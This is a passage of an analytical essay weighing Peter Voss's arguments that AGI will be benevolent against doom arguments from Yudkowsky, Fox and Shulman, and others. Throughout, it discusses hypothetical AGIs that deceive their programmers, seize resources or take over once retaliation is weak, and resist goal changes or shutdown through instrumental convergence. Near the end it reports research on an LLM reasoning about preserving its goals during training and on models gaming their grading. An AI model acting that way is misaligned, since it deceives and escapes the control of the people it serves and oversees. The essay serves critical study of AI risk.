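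That fits very well with Voss's point about survival instincts but badly with his Objectivist sympathies. New Ideal's *Debunking the Supernaturalism That Haunts Secular Ethics*, an essay from the Ayn Rand Institute's journal, attacks the morality of impartiality and singles out a citation of this book. If the Objectivists are right, a superior reasoner would reject impartial benevolence as mistaken. Voss can use Singer's argument only by giving up some of the self-interest he defended against Hall.

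An impartial AGI might not benefit humans either. It would weigh their interests against those of animals and perhaps of other machines, and could conclude that some other use of the planet would do more good. Singer's "some reason to believe" is about as strong a conclusion as his argument supports, and it concerns doing good in general rather than helping humans in particular.

### Self-interest when one side is much stronger

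Voss's other option is to keep the self-interest and argue that a rational egoist behaves well. This is often true among people, because shopkeepers who cheat lose customers and bullies make enemies. The argument is weaker when one party no longer has much to fear from the others.

Suppose an AGI can either cooperate with a group of people, which is worth 10 to it, or seize what they have, which is worth 15 minus the harm it suffers from their retaliation. If that harm is 8, seizure is worth only 7, so cooperating is better for it. If the harm is 1, seizure is worth 14. The AGI will switch to seizure once the harm drops below 5, even if its character and intelligence stay the same. An AGI that gets steadily stronger will reduce the harm that people can do to it.

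A defender of self-interest would say that this ignores the future. Over ten rounds cooperation is worth 100, while a thief who takes 14 once and then has nobody left to trade with gets nothing more. This reply holds as long as the AGI needs people. But if it could run the farms and factories itself after the seizure and earn 12 a round, it would make 14 plus nine times 12, or 122. If it could earn only 9 a round by itself, the total would be 95, and cooperation would again be better. People are safe in this model if they contribute more than the AGI could get without them. Voss expects that to change when machines do nearly all the work.

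Rand held that the interests of rational people don't really conflict, and that nobody may start using force against anyone else. Her critics raise the problem of the "prudent predator", a person who steals only when it is safe and profitable. One can reply that among humans such opportunities are rare, predators misjudge them, and the habit of looking for them corrupts a person's life. These replies are sensible, but they depend on human weaknesses. An AGI with excellent foresight would misjudge opportunities less often, so the better reasoning that Voss counts on weakens this defence.

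In *Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman distinguish instrumental benevolence, which is treating others well because it serves some further goal, from axiomatic benevolence, which is having their welfare among one's basic goals. They don't think people can count on either to appear spontaneously. Instrumental benevolence lasts only while it serves the further goal. A simple basic goal could lead a superintelligence to use up things that humans value, and a complex one could aim at any of a huge number of arrangements of matter, most of them no good for us. Fox and Shulman conclude that designers should engineer benevolence.

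The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon replied that he completely agreed with this conclusion but questioned some of the arguments against spontaneous benevolence. He explains his own optimism more clearly in his "New God Argument", where he reasons that as a civilisation's power to destroy itself grows, it will probably survive only if its compassion grows too, so any superhuman civilisation that exists is likely to be more compassionate than ours. This argument has some force for a society of many agents who can all wreck each other's work, but much less for a single AGI that humans build in a few years, because nothing has yet eliminated the uncompassionate designs. Since Cannon accepts that people should engineer benevolence, his disagreement with Fox and Shulman makes little practical difference.

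Yudkowsky's exchange with Goertzel includes a story about a programmer much like Voss. The programmer believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AGI can improve itself at most linearly, so he builds an absolutely selfish one. While the AGI is young, it relies on him for most of its information. He tells it that cooperation is in its interest and punishes it when it misbehaves, and it behaves as his theory predicts.

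The AI then becomes more capable than its programmer and realises that trading with humans is less profitable than turning them into "computronium", matter arranged for computing. It knows how to deceive him because he had to explain deception to teach it why cooperation was in its interest. It sends him a pleasing theory of human and machine prosperity and offers to design a much better antibiotic if he will let it experiment with protein synthesis. A year later the whole solar system is computronium. In the terms of the invented case, the programmer saw the AI behave well when the retaliation cost was 8 and mistook this for good character.

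Yudkowsky told this story to persuade Goertzel that developers need a systematic theory of AGI morality before they build anything powerful. He left the programmer unnamed and didn't openly aim the story at Voss. Voss shares the programmer's respect for self-interest but not his belief in linear improvement, since Voss expected an AGI to go far beyond human ability within months. He also doesn't propose to build a selfish AGI. Goertzel replied that such a failure could clearly happen, but that nothing he had read of Yudkowsky's gave even an intuitive estimate of how likely it was. His reply was reasonable, because the story shows how a test can fail to detect the problem but not how often that would happen.

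### Where Aigo's motives would come from

If an AGI has no evolved drives and no selfish agenda, its motives have to come from its designers, its teachers or its owner. The published design of Aigo covers little about what those motives would be. Its "cognitive emotions" and metacognition help it to learn and to check its reasoning. Voss told InTechnology that the team's curriculum teaches the system to think critically and avoid logical fallacies. These would all help it find out what is true, but wouldn't make it care whether people get hurt.

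Voss told InTechnology that the finished product would be a personal assistant that its user owns and that serves the user's agenda instead of a "mega corporation's". The idea is attractive, but he is describing loyalty rather than benevolence. It is also in tension with his 2005 lecture, where he found an AGI without a mind of its own "much more frightening" than one with a mind, because a mere tool is only as moral as its user.

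Suppose an owner asks the assistant for a letter that will trick an elderly aunt into signing over her house. The assistant understands that the letter is dishonest and foresees what will happen to the aunt. Voss imagined in the lecture that an AGI would whisper in its owner's ear, "is this a smart thing to do?" Some owners would drop the request at that point. If this one answers yes, the assistant has to write the letter or refuse, and knowing that honesty is a virtue doesn't determine which it will do.

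Aigo's knowledge graph might make the problem easier to handle than in an LLM. Designers could store a rule against defrauding people as labelled items that anyone can inspect, and give it priority over the owner's wishes. But Voss and Jovanović don't describe such a mechanism. They would have to decide which rules take priority, stop the system from revising them as it learns, and make sure it applies "defraud" correctly to cases nobody thought of. Voss accepted that somebody has to do this work when he told Boom Room that developers must design an AGI to help humans flourish, which is very close to what Fox and Shulman recommended.

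## Voss's objections to doom arguments, and the replies

Voss agrees that developers must design an AGI to help people, but in the early 2000s he opposed the Singularity Institute, which was asking them to do that. He and the Institute disagreed partly about when the work had to happen and partly about how badly things could go without it. Their disagreement is part of a wider dispute over doom arguments, which hold that AGI is likely to cause human extinction or permanent loss of control.

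### The Friendly AI dispute

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) laid out the theory behind the Institute's guidelines for developers. He asked them to assume that an AI might far surpass human ability, possibly very fast. On that assumption, they can't rely on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, and they shouldn't count on restraining it by force, so they have to get its goals right. Since programmers make mistakes, they also have to build the AI to pursue what they meant rather than a faulty definition of it.

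According to the Alignment Forum's summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, this work becomes necessary when the AI can resist changes to its top-level goals, and the extra effort is a small fraction of the effort of creating AI. If that is right, Voss had little to lose by doing the work early.

*About Peter Voss* lists Voss's essay on the guidelines as *SIAI's Guidelines for building "Friendly" AI*. His opposition also came up in May 2003, when the computer scientist Bill Hibbard criticized the Institute on different grounds. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) complained that the Institute ignored the politics of making AI safe. He added on a mailing list that the guidelines tried to control an AI's reflective thinking. He wanted developers to make the AI's reasoning accurate and build safety into its values, starting with simple measures of human happiness.

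Durant Schoon took Yudkowsky's side. In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003), he argued that an AI should understand why its values are good, so that it could rebuild them if its circumstances changed or someone tampered with them. An AI that followed the letter of a rule about happiness might dose everyone with microscopic antidepressant robots. According to Schoon, Yudkowsky's position was that designers should not try to build a mind at all unless they can ensure that it is competent to look after its own values. He said Goertzel and Voss held the opposing view.

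In a footnote, Schoon suggested that the dispute might be about *when* to work on Friendliness, not *whether* to. That reading fits Voss's lecture two years later, in Rothblatt and colleagues, where he described a core group of advisers at his company who were trying to think ahead and guide the technology. He cared about the question but didn't require an answer before going ahead.

Yudkowsky's book also gives some support to Voss's view that better reasoning generally produces better morality. He imagines a planet where two factions, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both ultimately want fewer accidents, so an AI that discovered which side was safer would settle the dispute. But this depends on the factions' shared goal. An AI that didn't care about accidents could study the same statistics and have no reason to act on them.

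### Fast takeoff and slow preparation

Schoon thought the timing question depended on how cautious one wants to be and how seriously one takes the possibility of a danger that arises too quickly for people to correct. Voss's answer about such a danger is surprising, because he expected AGI to improve very quickly.

Voss's essay *Why Machines will become Hyper-Intelligent before Humans do* states its thesis in the title, and the 2005 lecture gives reasons. An AGI will have its own design blueprints, which humans lack, and will probably become a very good programmer. Upgrading a brain is also much harder than building a stand-alone machine. Voss therefore predicted a "firm take-off" lasting "months rather than years". He thought practical limits on improving hardware and redesigning systems ruled out the most extreme scenario, a take-off within 24 hours.

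Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist who worked at Oxford, disagreed with Voss in an exchange. He expected a gradual takeoff in which humans also enhance themselves. If people improve along with their machines, they are less likely to face a mind far beyond their own with no time to adjust. Twenty years later, machines have improved enormously and human brains haven't, so Voss looks right that machines would come first. We still don't know whether the last stretch will take months.

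If takeoff lasts six months and a team needs a month to notice a fault in the system's motives, work out the cause and test a repair, the team gets about six attempts. By the later ones, the system would understand the team better than the team understands it. Aigo's short retraining times wouldn't help much, because the slow part is finding out what is wrong. Voss himself said that takeoff would be too fast for the legal system and society as a whole to keep up. Anyone who believes this has an unusually strong reason to settle an AGI's values before takeoff begins.

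He can resolve the tension by saying the values are unlikely to go wrong. But his argument for benevolence supports at most a tendency toward good values. Even a 90 per cent chance of good motives would leave a one-in-ten chance of bad ones, with a few months to deal with them.

A better defence of his order of work is that nobody can learn to shape an AGI's motives without a simpler system to study. That's a good reason to build one with the abilities of a child, and to stop there until researchers have examined it closely. Voss expects rapid self-improvement to begin once a system is "ready to learn", meaning it knows enough to study by itself, so researchers should check its motives before it reaches that level.

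Goertzel, the other opponent Schoon named, had more ways to reject the argument. In his 2010 essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, he complained that anyone who wanted a clear argument for the Institute's fear had to construct it themselves, so he did. In his rough reconstruction, an advanced AGI built without a provably Friendly architecture will probably have a hard takeoff. This will probably produce a superhuman system whose design comes from the vast majority of possible minds, which don't fit fragile human values well enough to keep humans happy and alive. Goertzel granted that the argument makes sense if one accepts its premises, but said he didn't accept them.

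Voss accepts something close to the first of these premises, so his case depends almost entirely on rejecting the second. He has a decent objection to it, which is that engineers try to build useful assistants and discard the ones that misbehave, rather than picking at random from all possible minds. But they would have to recognise misbehaviour in time, which again raises the issue of the months discussed earlier.

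Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, took a middle position that would suit Voss quite well. They thought that no method was likely to guarantee friendliness, but that developers could still bias the outcome, so throttling AGI development and proceeding recklessly weren't the only options. Voss is just as optimistic about going ahead, but he relies more on rationality itself to make AGI friendly.

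### "What drive would they have?"

Voss's favourite objection to doom arguments is that machines would have no motive to seize power. On Pivot Point Security's Virtual CISO Podcast (2023), he gave the example of his million artificial cancer researchers. "That's what they were built for, that's what they will do," he said, and he asked what could make them seize power instead. He blames films for the idea that they would. When a famous director asked him for advice on a script, Voss asked why the AIs couldn't end up helping humans, and the filmmakers told him that wasn't the ending they wanted.

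Voss contrasts this with how people behaved after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He says Americans wanted to hit somebody, accepted thin information about weapons of mass destruction and didn't think through whether war would get them what they wanted. He argues that an AGI wouldn't have the emotions that made people want to hit somebody, and should be better than humans at judging information and thinking through consequences.

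This mostly fails as a reply to Yudkowsky, who already agreed in 2001 that a machine wouldn't resent its makers. *Creating Friendly AI* has a section titled "Selfishness is an Evolved Trait", another that calls political rebellion by AIs an anthropomorphic absurdity, and a third on movie clichés. Yudkowsky's argument relies on what people now call instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any ambitious goal gives an agent reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and prevent others from changing the goal.

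Suppose Voss's cancer researchers estimate a 60 per cent chance of curing a certain cancer if they keep all their computers, and 40 per cent if the hospital takes half of them back for its own patients. If they want only a cure, they have a reason to keep the computers, even without fear, pride or a reproductive instinct. Better reasoning will only make the advantage clearer to them. Voss is right that they wouldn't want power for its own sake, but the effect on the hospital might be the same.

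Voss could reply that nobody needs to build researchers who care only about a cure. Their job could be to work on the problem with the machines they have, and stop when someone asks. Limiting the job this way is sensible and would remove much of the incentive. But the safety then comes from the limits. Someone has to write them, make sure the system understands them as intended, and keep them in place while it rewrites itself, which is most of what the Institute was asking for.

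In his 2005 lecture, Voss argued that the law needn't protect AGIs from people. He didn't believe AGIs would genuinely want life, power and protection, but if they did, he thought they would be "quite capable of looking after themselves". His opponents could cite this remark against him, because if he was wrong about what AGIs want, the same capability would make it hard to protect people from them.

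The economist Bryan Caplan gives a more careful version of Voss's scepticism. On Econlib (2016), he responded to Yudkowsky's short statement of the case for worry, which included the claim that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan called this flimsy, because no creature, group or species is automatically nice. He granted that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, but only because many governments will make them that way on purpose, and he found this no scarier than un-nice governments already are. He's right that "not automatically nice" is far from "deadly". But people get by among others who aren't nice because nobody is powerful enough to ignore everyone else, and a firm take-off could make an AI that powerful.

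Voss also attacks the people making the arguments. He told the podcast that an "AI risk industry" has received hundreds of millions of dollars and supports thousands of people, while nobody gets paid to debunk it. He singled out Bostrom for making a living by telling people how dangerous AI is. Such incentives can distort a field, and funders would do well to pay for good critics. But critics do exist. Goertzel (2015) examined Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* over 33 journal pages, and the academic philosophers Müller and Cannon criticised the same line of thought as part of their ordinary work. Voss earns his living from AGI too, and neither his income nor Bostrom's is evidence about how an AGI would behave.

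### The January 2026 debate

On 9 January 2026, Voss introduced an online debate between Yudkowsky, Sandberg, the philosopher Max More and the futurist Natasha Vita-More. All four had argued about these questions on the Extropians mailing list in the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author is openly pro-AI.

According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), Voss said in his introduction that consciousness is the most important issue in AI but not a scientific one, since no test for it exists. He believes that LLMs are already conscious, and pointed to the million or more people who use them as therapists. That is weak evidence, because people can confide in something that has no experiences, such as a diary. The claim also does little for his case against doom, because a conscious machine could be kind or cruel, and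 Voss thinks LLMs don't understand what they are doing. The speakers didn't discuss the claim at length.

Yudkowsky argued that any superintelligence built as a black box, a system whose inner workings its makers can't read, will end badly. When More asked whether this applied only to current LLM methods, Yudkowsky said developers would have to go "very white box" and end up with extremely different technology before he would reconsider.

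Voss could use this to defend Aigo. He told the podcast that it was "pretty wild" for companies worth billions to admit that they don't know how their own products produce answers, and Aigo's labelled knowledge graph is about as far from an LLM as any current design. This difference would be a better argument to put to Yudkowsky than missing drives. Voss would still have more to prove, since a person can read one link recording that Tina wants a cat, but may not see what a plan built from a hundred thousand links would lead to. Yudkowsky has also become more pessimistic, because watching how people handled black-box AI convinced him that they might fail with a white-box system as well.

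More asked why several AIs with different starting points and training should all turn against humans, and why they wouldn't settle for "good enough" or make trade-offs. Yudkowsky replied that a system with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will treat you much like a system with one. His example was Bill Gates, who wants many different things but won't give you a billion dollars. The reply shows that variety alone doesn't make a machine safe, but not that every design will lack friendly objectives. The claim that everyone dies if *anyone* builds superintelligence depends on something close to that being true, while Voss only needs his own design to be an exception.

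More's other main point was that waiting does harm, because everyone alive is dying of ageing and AGI might prevent it. Voss has long held a similar view. He describes his mission as bringing human-level AI to eight billion people, and in 2005 he called AGI the fastest and most direct way to improve the human condition and protect it, including from engineered diseases and other dangerous technologies.

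People would die during a delay whom AGI could have saved, and a rough calculation shows how much risk of extinction is worth accepting to save them. About 60 million people die each year. If AGI would end all death on the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths, which is 0.75 per cent of eight billion. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10 per cent to 9, for example, would save 80 million lives in expectation. If AGI prevented only a tenth of deaths at first, the break-even point would fall to 0.075 points, and counting future generations would lower it further. The argument with Voss and More should be about how much a year's delay would reduce the risk. Voss thinks it would reduce it very little.

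They could also say that enforcing a delay is itself dangerous. More warned that preventing AI development would require so much top-down control that it would threaten human freedom. Yudkowsky said that if the United States and China agreed that nobody should build superintelligence and North Korea defected, the two powers would bomb its data centres with conventional weapons. His view has changed a great deal since 2001, when, in words that Hibbard quotes, he expected any regulations from Congress to be "completely unworkable". Voss has not obviously changed his view since 2005, when he said that nobody could legislate against AGI or prevent it.

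Sandberg thought treaties were more powerful than they look, but he pointed out that AI is getting smaller and more efficient, which makes it hard to monitor. Voss is trying to speed up that trend. He told InTechnology that his systems would run on a five-year-old laptop and that he expected a personal assistant to fit on a smartphone-type device. If that works, inspectors who look for large data centres could miss an AGI, and Yudkowsky's treaty would not stop the kind of system Voss wants to build.

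### When the danger is the owner

Voss takes misuse more seriously than rogue machines. In the 2005 lecture he called the power of AGI in the wrong human hands "a much bigger concern" than any tendency of AGIs to be evil, and named the AGIs' good moral influence as the mitigating factor. In 2023 he described the risks of that year's AI as mostly mundane, like lying and cheating by email. He thought existing remedies for libel, false advertising and hacking would deal with a lot of them if people online had to identify themselves. He also thought semi-intelligent programs were too brittle to do great harm by themselves, since they tend to crash or get stuck.

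These remedies make sense for fraud but can't do much about a catastrophe such as a plague, because nobody could sue for damages afterward. Brittleness would also stop being a protection once AGI exists, because AGI is by definition not brittle.

The argument in Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) applies closely to Voss, though it doesn't address him. Nielsen thinks the fundamental danger of superintelligence is that it gives people raw power and makes dangerous technologies easier to create. In his view, many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. Even if Voss is right about AI's drives, he still faces this serious doom argument.

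His plan to give everyone a personal AGI makes this more pressing. If one person in a million would like to kill as many people as possible, eight billion owners would include 8,000 such people. An assistant that asks them whether this is smart might dissuade some, but it would have to dissuade or refuse nearly all of them.

Voss's best answer is that everyone else would have an AGI too. In the debate, Sandberg distinguished threats like computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers can keep in balance, from threats like nuclear weapons, which require control from above. He placed AI somewhere between them. Personal AGIs could plausibly defend their owners against scams and hacking, where the defender can repair the damage and learn from it. Engineered diseases look more like the nuclear case, because one successful attack could be catastrophic and vaccines take time to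 reach people. Sandberg thought this threat was plausible, and told the others that he had come close to making a bioweapon with an LLM's help. He favoured several layers of imperfect safeguards, but conceded that they would eventually fail.

### What current models can show

For most of this debate, both sides had only thought experiments. Some AI systems are now capable enough to study, although none works the way Voss wants.

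Apollo Research found that GLM-5.3, an LLM, occasionally reasons without prompting about how its actions during training will affect future models (*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, October 2026). It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

This counts against the claim that goal protection needs a drive from evolution. GLM-5.3 did not evolve, yet it sometimes reasons about how to keep a goal in place. This reasoning is also an early sign of the ability that, according to the summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, makes careful goal design necessary. Voss can take some comfort that the goals seemed to be what the developers wanted, but the model might have misread what they wanted, or they might change their minds.

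Voss can reasonably reply that LLMs learn from human writing, which is full of people who protect themselves and the things they care about, so GLM-5.3 may have picked up a human habit. If so, the finding is weaker evidence about intelligence in general. Aigo would be less likely to pick up such habits, even if it took facts from LLMs and Wikipedia, because a system can know that people resist change without being disposed to resist it itself.

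Still, the reasoning Apollo found seems to need only a goal, an awareness of being in training and the ability to see that present behaviour affects later versions. Voss wants a finished AGI to have aims, monitor its own thinking and understand the consequences of its actions. Such an AGI would have what it needs to work out this reasoning for itself, without learning it from human stories.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, gave a much starker warning at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026. He said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...*. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. This is an expert's forecast, so it should carry less weight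 than an experiment. But the mechanism he describes is quite specific, and it doesn't involve evolved drives either.

It also applies only partly to Aigo. Voss doesn't want to rely on reinforcement learning, and his staff teach the system through lessons. But they presumably keep the versions that pass their regression tests. That also selects for good test results, though far more weakly than automated training that makes enormous numbers of small adjustments. Christiano's figure of three years is about the systems companies are training now, so it can't serve as a forecast for Aigo. A decade of good behaviour by LLMs wouldn't show that Aigo was safe either.

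Voss could get more direct evidence from his own system. His team could give Aigo a goal, tell it that they will replace the goal tomorrow, and search its graph for any plan to stop them. Finding no such plan would be weak evidence if Aigo were at the level of a four-year-old, because it might not understand what was about to happen. The same result would be much stronger evidence just before Aigo was ready to learn on its own.
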